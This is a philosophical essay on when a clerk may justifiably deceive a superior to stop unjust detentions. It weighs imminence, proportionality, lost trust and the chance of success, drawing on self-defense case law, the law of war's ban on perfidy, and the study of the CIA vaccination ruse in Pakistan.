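She might lie before the legislators decide. If she tells them that the registry holds no addresses for the residents, they may drop the detention bill as unworkable. She cannot then say that the legislature agreed with her, since it never voted on the real situation. She also cannot defend a later lie by saying that the legislature never considered the matter, because she kept it from doing so. Section 3.02(2) of the Code similarly limits the defense for people who carelessly cause their own emergency.

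A lie told after a decision can distort the next one. Leno and Ingalls told the police exactly what they were doing, so anyone debating the needle law could take their needle exchange into account. Suppose they had forged prescriptions instead, and infections in Lynn had fallen. Legislators would have seen fewer infections in a city where everyone seemed to be obeying the prescription rule, and might reasonably have concluded that the rule was working. Similarly, if clerks across the country secretly shield residents from a detention law, the law will look milder than it is, and its opponents will find it harder to get it repealed.

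Deception can also undermine the comparison that Raz's argument depends on. Suppose false reports from the superior's staff reduce his accuracy from 90% to 75%, the same as the clerk's. When the two disagree, each will now be right half the time, so the clerk no longer has a reason to defer to him as the better judge. But he became less accurate because his subordinates lied to him. If they treat his mistakes as grounds for deceiving him further, they will make him still less reliable, and more lies will seem easier to justify.

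The damage a lie does in this way depends on what it is about. Coca-Vila thinks necessity can justify an employee forging a sick note to avoid losing her job when a pandemic has made it impossible to see a doctor in time. He thinks it can never justify a patient forging a medical certificate to get an organ transplant, even if the patient will otherwise die, because this defies the system that lawmakers set up and is unfair to everyone waiting in line.

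The forgeries also differ in what they mislead people about. If the employee really is ill, her employer is wrong about who examined her but right about whether she can work. The transplant officials are wrong about how sick the patient is, which is what they need to know to choose between patients.

The clerk can apply the same distinction. If she says that she cannot find the records, she stops her superior from carrying out the order, but he still knows who the residents are and why the police want them. If she alters the records to show that the residents have been cleared of suspicion, she changes the grounds on which he and others will decide what should happen to them. The first lie usually damages his judgment less, but it can still do harm, because he may spend public money reconstructing files that were never lost.

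This objection is weaker when the superior is knowingly taking part in a wrong, because he is not weighing the facts honestly. But other people usually rely on those facts too. If a judge later reviews the detentions, she will probably consult the same registry, and an altered entry will mislead her as well.

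## Must the harm be about to happen?

So far the clerk has been responding to an order she has already received, but people inside an institution often see a wrong coming much earlier. Suppose she hears in January that a new police chief wants to detain the residents in June. Nobody has asked the registry for anything yet. She could start hiding the records now, by misfiling them or by reporting that a leak has ruined them. If the harm must be imminent, meaning about to happen, she has to wait, perhaps until a lie can no longer help.

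### Imminence as a sign of necessity

Many criminal lawyers think imminence matters only as evidence of necessity. A person who faces an attack in the next few seconds usually has no other way to save himself. If the attack is weeks away, the attacker may change her mind, or the person threatened may find help. On this view, the harm need not be imminent if waiting would remove the last effective chance to act.

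In the standard example, from the legal scholar Paul Robinson, a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks it would be absurd to make the captive wait until the kidnapper stands over him with a knife. On this view, the test is how soon the captive must respond, not how soon the attack will come. The Model Penal Code partly adopts this view by allowing force that the defender believes is "immediately necessary" on the present occasion. Robinson finds even that too strict, since it might make the captive wait for the last morning.

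Suppose the registry's files will move to police headquarters in March and the detentions are planned for June. On Robinson's view, the clerk's deadline is March, not June. She would still have to show that nothing milder would work, which is hard in January, when the inspector or a court has months to stop the plan.

### The killing of J. T. Norman

Much of the debate concerns women who kill abusive husbands, as in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State v. Norman* (1989). In June 1985 Judy Norman shot her husband three times in the back of the head while he slept. According to her evidence, he had abused her for about twenty years, beating her, putting out cigarettes on her skin, forcing her into prostitution and often threatening to kill her. The evening before the shooting, sheriff's deputies told her they needed a warrant to arrest him. She said he would kill her if she had him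 arrested, and within an hour she took an overdose. The next day she went to apply for welfare, but he followed her, interrupted the interview and made her come home.

The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defense, and the jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter. An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the state's Supreme Court restored the conviction and her six-year sentence. It held that self-defense requires a killer to reasonably believe that she would otherwise have suffered death or great bodily harm immediately. A psychologist had testified that Norman thought her death was inevitable. The court replied that believing harm is inevitable at some indefinite time is not the same as believing it is imminent. It feared that a looser rule would make "opportune homicide" lawful based on subjective predictions.

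Justice Martin argued in dissent that imminence is not simply a matter of measurable time. A woman who never feels safe, even when her husband is asleep, may reasonably believe that the next attack is imminent and could be fatal.

The majority defended the imminence requirement as ensuring that people kill only when they must. If that is its purpose, the court should have been more willing to let a jury decide whether Norman had any alternative. The majority thought she had plenty of time to use other means, but there was evidence that she had tried several without success. The majority had better reason to doubt that her husband had ever injured her badly enough to justify deadly force, though that is a question of proportionality.

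In *State v. Grant*, the Supreme Court of North Carolina later declined to overrule the decision. Maryland has been more lenient. Maryland Appellate Blog's *Clear and Present Danger* (2017) describes a ruling that an abused wife who hires a killer can argue imperfect self-defense, which reduces murder to manslaughter. She must actually have believed she was in imminent danger, but the belief need not have been reasonable.

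### Ferzan on aggression

In *Defending Imminence*, the legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan treats self-defense as a right to respond to aggression. She sees imminence as the *actus reus* of aggression, the outward act that turns a bad intention into an attack, and so rejects the idea that it is only a sign of necessity. In her view, the right comes from the aggression, and the defender's need to act only limits it.

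In one of her examples, two friends both carry guns. B is having an affair with A's wife and reasonably believes that A will eventually find out and shoot him, and that A will draw faster. If people may kill as early as they must to defend themselves effectively, B may kill A now, even though A has done nothing and intends B no harm.

Ferzan also objects to trading the likelihood of an attack against the defender's chance of stopping it. Suppose there is now a 30% chance that A will try to kill B, and B has a 70% chance of success if he acts. Later, the chance of an attack will be 70% and B's chance of success will be 30%. B's chance of stopping a real attack is 21% either way. But if he kills A now, there is a 70% chance that he has killed someone who would never have attacked him, compared with 30% if he waits.

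Ferzan does not limit people to acting against aggressors. She compares killing a person who has not attacked to the sailors' killing of the boy in the lifeboat, which she calls self-preference. Such a killing needs a lesser-evil justification, which many jurisdictions do not allow for homicide. A person defending herself, by contrast, may kill several culpable aggressors to save her own life.

Ferzan agrees that Robinson's captive may kill at once, because the kidnapping is already a continuing attack. She thinks the same of Judy Norman, who was in effect a hostage. She therefore defends the imminence requirement but rejects the result in Norman's case.

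Her account is less strict about time than its title suggests. Robert Schopp, another legal scholar, describes two hikers crossing a desert, one of whom has repeatedly tried to kill the other. The attacker overtakes his victim, who has sprained an ankle, and vows to fill his own canteen at the next water hole and then poison it. The injured hiker can stop him only now, well before anyone drinks the poison. Ferzan says he may do so, because the attacker's declared intention, recent attempts and present ability to do harm amount to aggression. She admits that imminence is sometimes too restrictive a test.

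The remaining requirement is that the aggressor has already done something, even if the harm is not close in time. This is more plausible than a strict time limit, and it suits institutions, which often take months to carry out a wrong. The police chief has already acted against the residents if he has signed an order to detain them in June, but he may have done nothing yet if the clerk has heard only that he would like to detain them.

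### Preemption in war

International lawyers take their strict test for striking first from the *Caroline* affair, in which British forces attacked Americans who were helping Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming," and leave no time for deliberation.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer allows states to act somewhat earlier. A state may strike first if its enemy has shown an intention to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He rejects preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears a neighbor's growing power, whatever the neighbor has done.

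George Fletcher makes a similar distinction in FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense*. He thinks Egypt posed an imminent threat to Israel in 1967, when it massed troops on the border and threatened total destruction, but that the Iraqi nuclear reactor Israel later bombed was only a potential threat.

Walzer combines the two views of imminence. He considers what the defender would lose by waiting, as Robinson does, but he also follows Ferzan in requiring the enemy to have done something. The philosopher David Luban gives a practical reason for requiring some act by the enemy. Without that requirement, ordinary decisions about weapons or alliances could trigger a war, and two hostile states could each claim a right to attack the other first.

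Deception can escalate in the same way. If the clerk may deceive her superior because he might one day misuse the records, he too may deceive her because she might one day hide them. Each would then have better grounds for distrusting the other. Allowing a lie only after the other person has taken some wrongful step helps to prevent this.

### Emergencies in Canadian law

Canadian courts require imminent peril for a different reason. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), smugglers were taking marijuana from Colombia to Alaska when their ship had mechanical trouble in bad weather. They sought safety on the Canadian coast, where the ship ran aground. The captain feared the ship would capsize and had the cargo unloaded. Police seized the marijuana, and prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing it and possessing it for trafficking.

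The smugglers pleaded necessity, and a jury acquitted them. PastPaperHero's *Perka v. The Queen*, a summary for law students, reports that an appeals court ordered a new trial because of errors in the proceedings and the jury instructions, and that the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Supreme Court also required the three elements of necessity that Canadian courts still use, including a clear and imminent peril.

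In *Perka v The Queen*, Justice Dickson treats necessity as an excuse because it would be unjust to punish people who had no other viable or reasonable choice. A crew on a ship that may capsize is in that position.

In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada found that Robert Latimer was not facing imminent peril when he killed his twelve-year-old daughter. She had severe cerebral palsy, had five or six seizures a day and was thought to be in great pain. When he learned that doctors wanted to operate on her again, he decided to end her life and did so with exhaust fumes from his truck. The trial judge did not let the jury consider necessity, and the Supreme Court agreed that there was no realistic basis for any of the defence's three elements.

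The court found no imminent peril because neither the girl's condition nor the proposed surgery threatened her life. Her continuing pain was not an emergency, particularly since better pain treatment was available. Latimer could also have kept caring for her or let an institution do so. Killing her was out of all proportion to the suffering he wanted to prevent.

In the Canadian cases, imminence helps to show that the defendant had no real choice. A clerk who claims that her planned deception is justified does not need to show that, so she can learn little from those cases about how early she may begin.

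### Deceiving people now to avoid harming them later

Lars Christie and Cécile Fabre debate a case of planned deception, in which a Green agent joins the household of a Blue commander and deceives the commander's innocent relatives. Fabre now accepts that the agent may do this deliberately, and her change of mind commits her to a view about timing.

When the agent first deceives the relatives, they threaten nobody. Christie argues that if they later found him out and were about to tell the commander, the agent might be justified in harming them seriously, perhaps even in killing them. Christie concludes that the agent may deceive them now to prevent that situation. Fabre notes that people who think defenders must wait until a threat is imminent would reject this argument. She accepts it because she thinks it is sometimes permissible to harm people before they become a threat.

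Fabre disagrees with part of Christie's explanation. Christie says the agent can justify the deception on paternalistic grounds, since it spares the relatives serious harm and keeps them from wrongfully endangering him. Fabre replies that paternalism means acting for someone's good when that person refuses consent or presumably would. If the relatives could justifiably refuse to be deceived for their own good, deceiving them on that ground would wrong them. But if they have reason to welcome the deception, as Christie also says, the agent may presume their consent and is not acting paternalistically.

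Fabre thinks the man may even have a duty to deceive them for their sake. If they learned his identity, they would have to choose between exposing someone on a justified mission and hiding the truth from the commander. The longer they hid it, the more danger they would be in.

She keeps her original argument about side effects for people who will never threaten the agent.

The argument gives less support to very early deception than it may seem to. The commander is already preparing an attack when the agent arrives, so only the relatives' possible part in it is still in the future. The agent also creates the danger of exposure by joining the household. He cannot justify deceiving the relatives by saying that he would otherwise have to hurt them, unless he was justified in going there.

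Suppose the police chief has signed the detention order, and an innocent archivist might come across the misfiled records and report them. Under Christie's argument, the clerk could justifiably deceive the archivist in March to avoid having to lock him in the basement in June. If she has heard only a rumor about the chief's plans, she has much less reason to deceive the archivist, because she may not need to hide the records.

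### How early may a deceiver begin?

The clerk has better reasons to start early than someone planning to use force. Deception works best on people who suspect nothing. A report of water damage seems routine in January, but not the day after the police ask for the files. She can also "find" misfiled records again if the plan comes to nothing, but B can't bring his friend back to life. Ferzan's worry about harming people who would never have attacked matters less when the harm is a wasted afternoon.

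So imminence should not be a separate condition on deception. But if the superior has not yet done anything wrong, he is not liable to be deceived, and the clerk must justify an early lie as the lesser evil.

The main objection to lying early is that the threat may never materialize. By June the chief may have lost his job, or a court may have stopped him. Joshua Dressler, whom Ferzan treats as another defender of imminence as a sign of necessity, calls human beings the "wild cards" in any prediction and argues that the risk of error rises dangerously when people predict something far in the future.

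The clerk would also have to keep the deception going for five months. In April a resident may need her record to renew her passport. The clerk would then have to either produce it and risk exposure or lie to a person she is trying to protect. An auditor may ask to see the damaged files. And if the superior tells the police in January that the records are ruined, the police may never make the request that would have shown the clerk what they wanted, and she could go on hiding the files from a threat that never existed.

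Lazar's way of comparing options lets us weigh these considerations together. Suppose, as before, that the detentions would cause 20 units of harm, and that a lie told when the order arrives would cause 6 and have a 60% chance of preventing them. Lying in January would raise that chance to 80%. Let p be the probability that the order ever comes.

If the clerk waits, she lies only if the order comes, so she can expect to inflict 6p of harm and avert 12p. If she lies in January, she can expect to avert 16p, but she inflicts the whole harm of the early lie, E, whether or not the order comes. The early lie is necessary only if the extra harm it inflicts, E − 6p, is no greater than the extra harm it averts, 16p − 12p, so E can be at most 10p. If waiting would leave her with no way to help, it would inflict and avert nothing, and the limit would rise to 16p.

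| Probability of the order | Most harm the early lie may do if a later lie could still work | Most harm it may do if January is the last chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 3 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 14.4 |

If the probability is 30%, an early lie that inflicts 6 units of harm is unnecessary even if January is the clerk's last chance. Misfiling the records might inflict only 2 units, which is within both limits. But if the missing files cause another quarter of a unit of harm each month, the total will reach 3.25 by June, which is too much if she could have waited and lied later.

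She can sometimes keep the advantages of an early start without deceiving anyone yet. In January she can find out which files the police would need, make safe copies and ask a lawyer whether a judge could seal the originals. If the files are due to move in March, she can wait until the last week of February to decide whether to deceive anyone, when she may know whether the chief has signed anything.

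## Which harms count against a deception?

The clerk can make these comparisons only if she knows which harms to count against a lie, since leaving out enough of them can make almost any lie look proportionate. Her superior's wasted search clearly counts. It is less clear whether she should also count a colleague's later lie for a bad reason, or the public's future doubts about the registry.

### Which benefits and harms to compare

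Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* that few kinds of benefit can help to justify a war, while nearly every kind of harm counts against it. The pleasure bored soldiers would get from combat is irrelevant, for example, but the suffering of soldiers who don't want to fight counts in full.

The benefits that count are mainly those of achieving the just cause. Some further aims, such as deterrence, could not justify a war on their own but can add to the case once there is a just cause. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain had a just cause for war, but the islands were so remote and thinly populated that the benefit of defending them may not have outweighed the harm of the war. Hurka thinks deterring other aggressors may have done more to make the war proportionate. Similarly, the clerk may hope that a failed search will discourage the police from misusing the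 registry again. That hope would not justify deceiving a superior who had asked for nothing improper, but it can strengthen her case once the residents are in danger.

Hurka suggests, more tentatively, that some benefits count only if they result from achieving the aim and not merely from the means. If military spending ends a recession, that benefit doesn't count, because it comes only from the means. But if an aggressor had seized enough oil fields to drive up the world price, the economic relief from ending the occupation would count. In the clerk's case, if the lie keeps one of the residents free to run his bakery, his employees' jobs count in its favor, but any valuable old maps found during the search for the missing records do not.

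The comparison also needs a baseline. A state cannot call its war proportionate just because it would otherwise have fought a worse one, so Hurka compares war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. Likewise, the clerk cannot defend her lie by saying that she would otherwise have burned the building down. If handing over the list would be wrong, she should compare the lie with something permissible, such as resigning. Resigning would probably save nobody, so the detentions would still count almost in full as harm the lie prevents.

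### The superior and everyone else

The limit on justifiable harm depends on who suffers it, so narrow proportionality applies to people who are liable to harm and wide proportionality to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Victor, who can stop Andy's attack only by throwing a grenade that will also hurt a bystander, Billy. Victor may do Andy more harm than Andy threatens to do, but he can justify hurting Billy only if the good he achieves is considerably greater than the harm to Billy. He therefore has to assess the two injuries separately instead of adding them together.

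A lie can do a liable person more harm than he is liable to. Suppose the superior knows that the detentions are unlawful and is liable to a day of searching and a reprimand, but the lie would make him lose his job. Some philosophers accept a combined justification in such cases, in which the clerk could justify part of the harm by the superior's liability but would have to justify the rest as the lesser evil.

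How the harm comes about may also matter. On one view, a person can be liable to more harm when it stops him from threatening others than when it uses him as a means. When the clerk tells her superior that the records are lost, she only stops him from compiling the list. If she tricked him into signing a false report that sent the police to the wrong town, she would be using him to mislead them, and he might take the blame. She would need a stronger reason for that, even if both lies took up the same amount of his time.

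Philosophers disagree about whether a partial excuse lowers the limit. Several think that a superior who gave in to mild pressure from the police would be liable to less than one who acted freely. Quong, who bases liability on how people treat the rights of others, objects that two muggers who threaten the same attack are liable to the same defensive harm, even if friends pushed one of them into it, because the limit depends on the importance of the right under threat. That seems right for physical attacks, where the victim needs the same protection either way. A deceiver who can choose between a mild lie and a cruel one has more room to take excuses into account.

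### What a deception can cost

Most of the costs of a deception fall on people other than the person deceived.

| Cost | Who bears it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lost control over a choice | The superior | Narrow if he is liable, otherwise wide |
| Bad decisions based on false information | The superior and anyone his decisions affect | Narrow for a liable superior, wide for others |
| Direct harm to third parties | For example, an archivist who takes the blame | Wide |
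| Tighter supervision | Other clerks and the public | Wide |
| Lost trust in honest reports | People who need others to believe them | Wide |
| A precedent for worse deceivers | The people they harm | Wide |

The harm caused by the superior's bad decisions counts against a deception, in addition to his loss of control. If he is deceived into believing that a flood destroyed the records, he may close the archive for repairs, and a widow who needs her marriage certificate to claim a pension will have to wait.

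People close to the target may suffer in less obvious ways. *Review of “The Ethics of Undercover Policing”* points out that a gang leader's mother may never regain her ability to trust other people after learning that her friend was an undercover officer.

A discovered lie usually leads to tighter supervision. The registry might require two signatures on every report of a missing file, which would slow down clerks who have never lied. It might also send a duplicate of each record to police headquarters. The next clerk who needed to protect someone would then have no way to do so, and the first clerk's successful lie would have contributed to the harm done to future victims.

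Others can copy her method without sharing her reasons. A colleague who takes bribes could hide a debtor's file and tell the same story about a flood. If caught, he could claim that he acted from conscience, as she did. But he might have lied even without her example, so she should count against her deception only the lies that it makes easier or more likely.

Some of these harms overlap. If the superior orders an audit because he no longer believes his staff, the audit is both a result of lost trust and a form of supervision, but the clerk should count it only once.

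### Why lost trust counts

The archivist's trouble is easy to recognize as a harm, but a deceiver may leave out lost trust because it is spread so thinly. Kant thought every lie does this harm. In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, he argues that a liar does what he can to make declarations in general less credible. Contracts and the rights they create depend on credible declarations, so a lie wrongs humanity as a whole even if it hurts nobody in particular. Kant concludes that one may not lie even to the murderer at the door. But a person can agree that lies damage something everyone depends on and still think that other considerations can outweigh the damage.

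John Stuart Mill counts damage to trust as a harm to be weighed. In *Utilitarianism* he argues that every departure from the truth somewhat weakens trust in human assertion, which he considers the main support of social well-being. He still allows exceptions, such as when only a denial can keep information from a wrongdoer and save someone from great and undeserved harm. He wants people to recognize these exceptions and define their limits, so that the exceptions weaken trust as little as possible.

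Bok argues in *Lying* that even a lie that seems too small to matter counts, because lies accumulate. People imitate lies, retaliate for them, and lie to forestall deception they suspect. She compares trust to air and water, which everyone needs and which many small acts can pollute. On this view, the clerk should ask what happens to trust in the registry if people in her position often do as she does.

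A lie does the most damage to trust when it imitates a true report that people seldom make, so even a few lies can do a lot of harm. Suppose officials request 100 records and the registry really cannot find two of them. If clerks falsely report one more as lost, only 1% of their answers are lies, but a third of the reports of lost records are false. Officials can still believe clerks who say they have found a record, but they now have good reason to question a clerk whose records really did go missing.

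### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war treats deceptions differently according to the kind of trust they exploit. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Diplomats adopted the Protocol in 1977 and it came into force in 1978, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

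*Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page by the NATO-linked cyber defense center CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. The ICRC's examples include faking surrender, pretending to be wounded or a civilian, and misusing the red cross emblem.

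An enemy fooled by dummy tanks will look more closely at tanks. But if soldiers raise a white flag and then open fire, their enemy learns to distrust white flags and may shoot the next soldiers who really want to surrender. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* describes the purpose of the ban on perfidy as preventing false claims to the law's protections from weakening the law itself. *Law-of-War Perfidy*, an article in the Military Law Review, argues that states have defined perfidy too narrowly, and stresses that good faith lets enemies keep using the law of war as a trusted means of communication.

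The same distinction applies to the clerk's choice between lies. If she reports that the records are lost, she exploits her superior's trust in a routine report. If she instead keeps the police out of the building by reporting a gas leak, her superior may lose no more, but she exploits a warning that people need to obey at once, without checking it. After discovering that the warning was false, some staff may stay at their desks during a real leak. False medical emergencies and invented complaints of abuse do similar harm. A deceiver should give much more weight to the loss of trust when her lie exploits a signal that protects people.

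The permission for ruses is harder to apply to the clerk's case. Enemies at war expect to be misled about tanks, whereas the superior does not expect his own staff to mislead him about files. So the clerk can use the law of war to rank her lies, but not to show that even the mildest is permissible.

### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

Economists have measured the aftermath of one deception that abused a protective role. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. He hired health workers who didn't know about the plan. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long attacked vaccination as a Western plot, then claimed that vaccinators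 might be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, studied 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Most parents who have a child vaccinated against polio do so in the first three months. For children born after July 2011, those months all came after the news broke, while children born by February 2011 were mostly past them by then. The economists compared the change in vaccination rates between these groups across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties, assuming that parents in high-support districts were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages. This difference-in-differences method removes the effects of nationwide trends and fixed differences between districts. They counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it recorded on a card.

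For each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points. The shares for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. These declines are 12% to 20% of the average rates. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), the journal version, reports that vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to those at the 10th percentile.

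Several findings suggest that parents had lost trust. Girls' vaccination rates fell by about three percentage points more than boys', which fits with parents believing the rumor that the vaccine was meant to sterilize Muslim girls. The number of vaccination drives changed no differently in high-support districts than in others, so a shortage of vaccines is unlikely to explain the decline. Parents in high-support districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor, though the ruse had involved only vaccines.

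Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also estimate that each standard deviation of support was associated with about 0.83 more polio cases per district per year, an increase nearly as large as the average number of cases. This evidence is weaker because it covers only four years, including 2014, when attackers had already begun killing vaccination workers. The vaccination estimates mostly avoid that problem because the violence began in July 2012.

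The study cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that exploited it. Because it compares districts with one another, it would also miss any loss of trust that was equal across the country. Vaccination rates partly recovered among children born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccinators had enlisted religious leaders to vouch for the vaccines, so the damage may not have been permanent.

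Even with these reservations, the ruse looks disproportionate. Bin Laden was plausibly liable to deception, but the children who went without vaccines had nothing to do with him, so the harm to them had to meet the wide standard. It is still unclear whether the CIA obtained any DNA from the compound, so it is hard to credit the ruse with much benefit.

In Pakistan, a powerful state deceived families who had little protection against it, and parents learned that a health worker at the door might be working against people in the house. The clerk would be deceiving an official with more power than she has, which changes who loses trust in whom. If her lie comes out, the residents learn that someone at the registry protected them, and they may trust the registry more. Her superior will doubt his staff, and unlike the parents, he can respond with audits and dismissals.

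The clerk therefore can't estimate the size of her effect from the size of the Pakistani one. But the study does show that the acts of a few people can reduce trust in a whole occupation and harm people far removed from both the deceiver and her target. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann warn that groups that want to spread mistrust can magnify the damage. A politician who wanted to replace the registry's staff, for example, could use one clerk's lie to discredit them all.

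### If nobody finds out

A lie that stays secret can still harm the person deceived. If the clerk's superior believes for the rest of his life that the records were lost, he will go on trusting his staff, but his trust is useful to him only as long as their reports are true. The secret lie spares him suspicion, but he is still mistaken, and the mistake can harm him more than suspicion would, because a suspicious man would at least check.

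The clerk also can't know that her lie will stay secret. If exposure would do 30 units of harm to trust in registries across the country, a 10% chance of exposure adds 3 units to the expected harm. Bok warns that liars tend to underestimate such risks because they judge their own lies too favorably.

A general permission to lie would do harm even if nobody ever caught a liar. If it became widely known that clerks felt free to lie for a good cause whenever they expected to get away with it, officials would doubt honest reports without having discovered a false one. The clerk can publicly defend a narrow exception for grave wrongs, as Mill wanted, but an exception for undetectable lies works only if people don't know about it.

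### If the authority does not deserve to be trusted

A second argument for dismissing the harm is that trust between an unjust authority and its staff has no value. This is partly right. A police force that hunts escaped slaves works better when its informants are reliable, so a lie that makes the force doubt them may do further good. The clerk need not regret that her superior will find it harder to organize unlawful detentions.

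An unjust authority also uses its staff's reports for legitimate purposes. Officials may use the same registry to record births, pay pensions and help rescuers find out who lives in a flooded street. Honest reports can even protect the people the authority threatens. If the police confuse a resident with a wanted man of the same name, a clerk can clear him by producing his record. But if the police have discovered an earlier lie, they may not believe her and may arrest him anyway.

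The ban on perfidy applies to both armies, although usually at most one of them has a just cause. Soldiers on the just side need the enemy to respect a white flag, and the enemy will soon stop respecting it if those soldiers abuse it. The clerk should therefore ask what people use trust for, and who would suffer without it, before she discounts it. Officials' trust in their clerks would have almost no value in a registry that existed only to compile lists for unlawful arrests, but few registries are like that.

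### If other people choose to do the harm

The clerk might accept that all these harms are real but deny responsibility for them, because they depend on other people's choices. Her superior decides to fire the archivist, and a corrupt colleague decides to copy her story. In Pakistan, the Taliban chose to spread rumors and parents chose to refuse vaccines.

Other people's choices sometimes reduce the weight of a harm. If some terrorists respond to a just war with suicide attacks, Hurka thinks their own deaths do not count against the war at all, because they chose to die. It is harder to say how much the deaths of the civilians they kill should count. The same question arises when enemy troops retreat into a city. International law seems to give the civilians there full weight, but an American commander at Nasiriyah in Iraq held the Iraqi soldiers responsible for civilian deaths because they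 had drawn the marines into populated areas.

Hurka does not settle the matter, but he rejects the idea that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. He also sees a reason to discount harms caused by wrongdoers, because they should not be able to protect themselves by behaving badly. Suppose the superior announces that he will fire ten clerks if anyone deceives him. If the clerk had to count all ten dismissals in full, his threat might make her lie disproportionate, and a crueler superior would be safer from deception than a decent one.

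Even so, the ten clerks would lose their jobs, and they have done nothing to make their loss matter less. The clerk can claim at most a modest discount, since many philosophers think enabling others to do harm is easier to justify than doing it directly. The discount could still decide a close case. In the clerk's earlier numbers, the archivist's dismissal made the lie unnecessary, but the lie would pass again if that dismissal counted at half its weight.

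A deceiver has no grounds for discounting harms that result from another person's reasonable choice. An auditor who orders new checks after discovering a false report is doing his job, and the delays he causes are a foreseeable result of her lie. Nor should she treat wrongful reactions as surprises when there is a record of them. The Taliban, for example, had spread rumors about vaccines for years before the CIA gave them better evidence.

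Heavily discounting harms that depend on someone else's decision would also weaken the clerk's own reason for not handing over the list. The list harms nobody until the police choose to use it, so under such a discount she could compile it and treat the detentions as their responsibility.

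## Must the deception be likely to succeed?

A lie that nobody believes can do all the harm of a lie without preventing anything. Suppose the clerk's superior saw the shelves this morning and will probably not believe that the records are lost. The success condition requires an act to have a reasonable chance of averting the harm, so it would rule out the clerk's lie. That seems sensible, but the same condition would also rule out fighting back by a person facing certain death.

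### Success in war and in self-defense

The condition is easiest to accept in war. Daniel Statman, quoted in Hereth's *Honorable Survivors* (2022), reasons that a failed war kills a terrible number of people and achieves little or nothing. McInerney explains in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion* that success here normally means achieving the just cause. A state that fights to expel an invader succeeds only if the invader leaves, however bravely its soldiers fight.

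Statman then imagines Wayne, whose shelter is surrounded by men who want to kill him. Wayne could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets before the others kill him. The shots cannot save him, so they look gratuitous, and the necessity condition seems to require him to submit. Statman thinks this result refutes any theory that implies it. He finds the same problem in the Warsaw ghetto uprising of April 1943, when Jews took up arms against deportation to the Treblinka death camp, knowing that almost all of them would die. If defense must be likely to save lives, the Jews had no right to kill the Germans in self-defense.

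One response is to keep the condition for war and relax it for individuals. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends this distinction using assumptions about political authority. A person may defend herself even when her prospects are poor. But Uniacke sets a minimum in a passage quoted in Husak's *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (2018). A defender who does not believe that his force can fend off the threat at all cannot justify it as self-defense. Wayne may therefore try to escape even if he is unlikely to succeed, but if he knows that shooting is useless, he needs some other justification for it.

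The Blog of the APA's *Against the Odds* (2024) explains why governments might face a stricter rule. Soldiers fight because someone commands them to, so a government that orders a hopeless defense sacrifices other people's lives, whereas Wayne has already lost his own. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, adds that war usually kills innocent people, and that justifying their deaths normally requires a likelihood of success. *Against the Odds* also takes seriously the worry that the condition favors the strong, since an aggressor could make resistance wrong simply by becoming powerful enough.

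The clerk acts alone, as Wayne does, but like the government she puts other people at risk. Her lie may get the archivist fired or make the police suspicious of the residents, and she has probably not asked any of them whether the attempt is worth it. The more other people stand to lose, the more likely her lie must be to succeed. If the only person who would suffer is a superior who knowingly takes part in the detentions, she can justify a lie that is much less likely to work.

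If the police already have a copy of the list, the lie cannot succeed, and it may wrong even a guilty superior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who has swallowed a fatal dose of poison and cannot save himself. Jeff McMahan thinks people are liable only to necessary harm, so the poisoner is not liable to be harmed. Helen Frowe allows that a person can be liable to more harm than necessary, but only if the harm is a means of averting the threat, so she reaches the same verdict. Other philosophers hold that the poisoner's own conduct determines what he is liable to, whether or not harming him does any good. McMahan and Frowe have the better view, because a clerk who wastes her superior's day for no purpose is punishing him, and she needs an argument that he deserves it and that it is her place to punish him.

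### Does the condition follow from proportionality?

If hope of success is only a part of proportionality, as Hurka argues, then how likely a lie must be to succeed depends on how much harm it does. In the clerk's case, the detentions would cause 20 units of harm and the lie 6, so the lie is proportionate only if it has at least a 30% chance of preventing them. A lie that causes only 1 unit of harm needs a 5% chance. The necessity condition can require a higher chance. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan, like Lazar, treats necessity as a trade-off between success and harm. If the clerk could instead refuse, causing 2 units of harm and averting an expected 5, the lie that causes 6 must avert an expected 9 or more, which requires at least a 45% chance of success.

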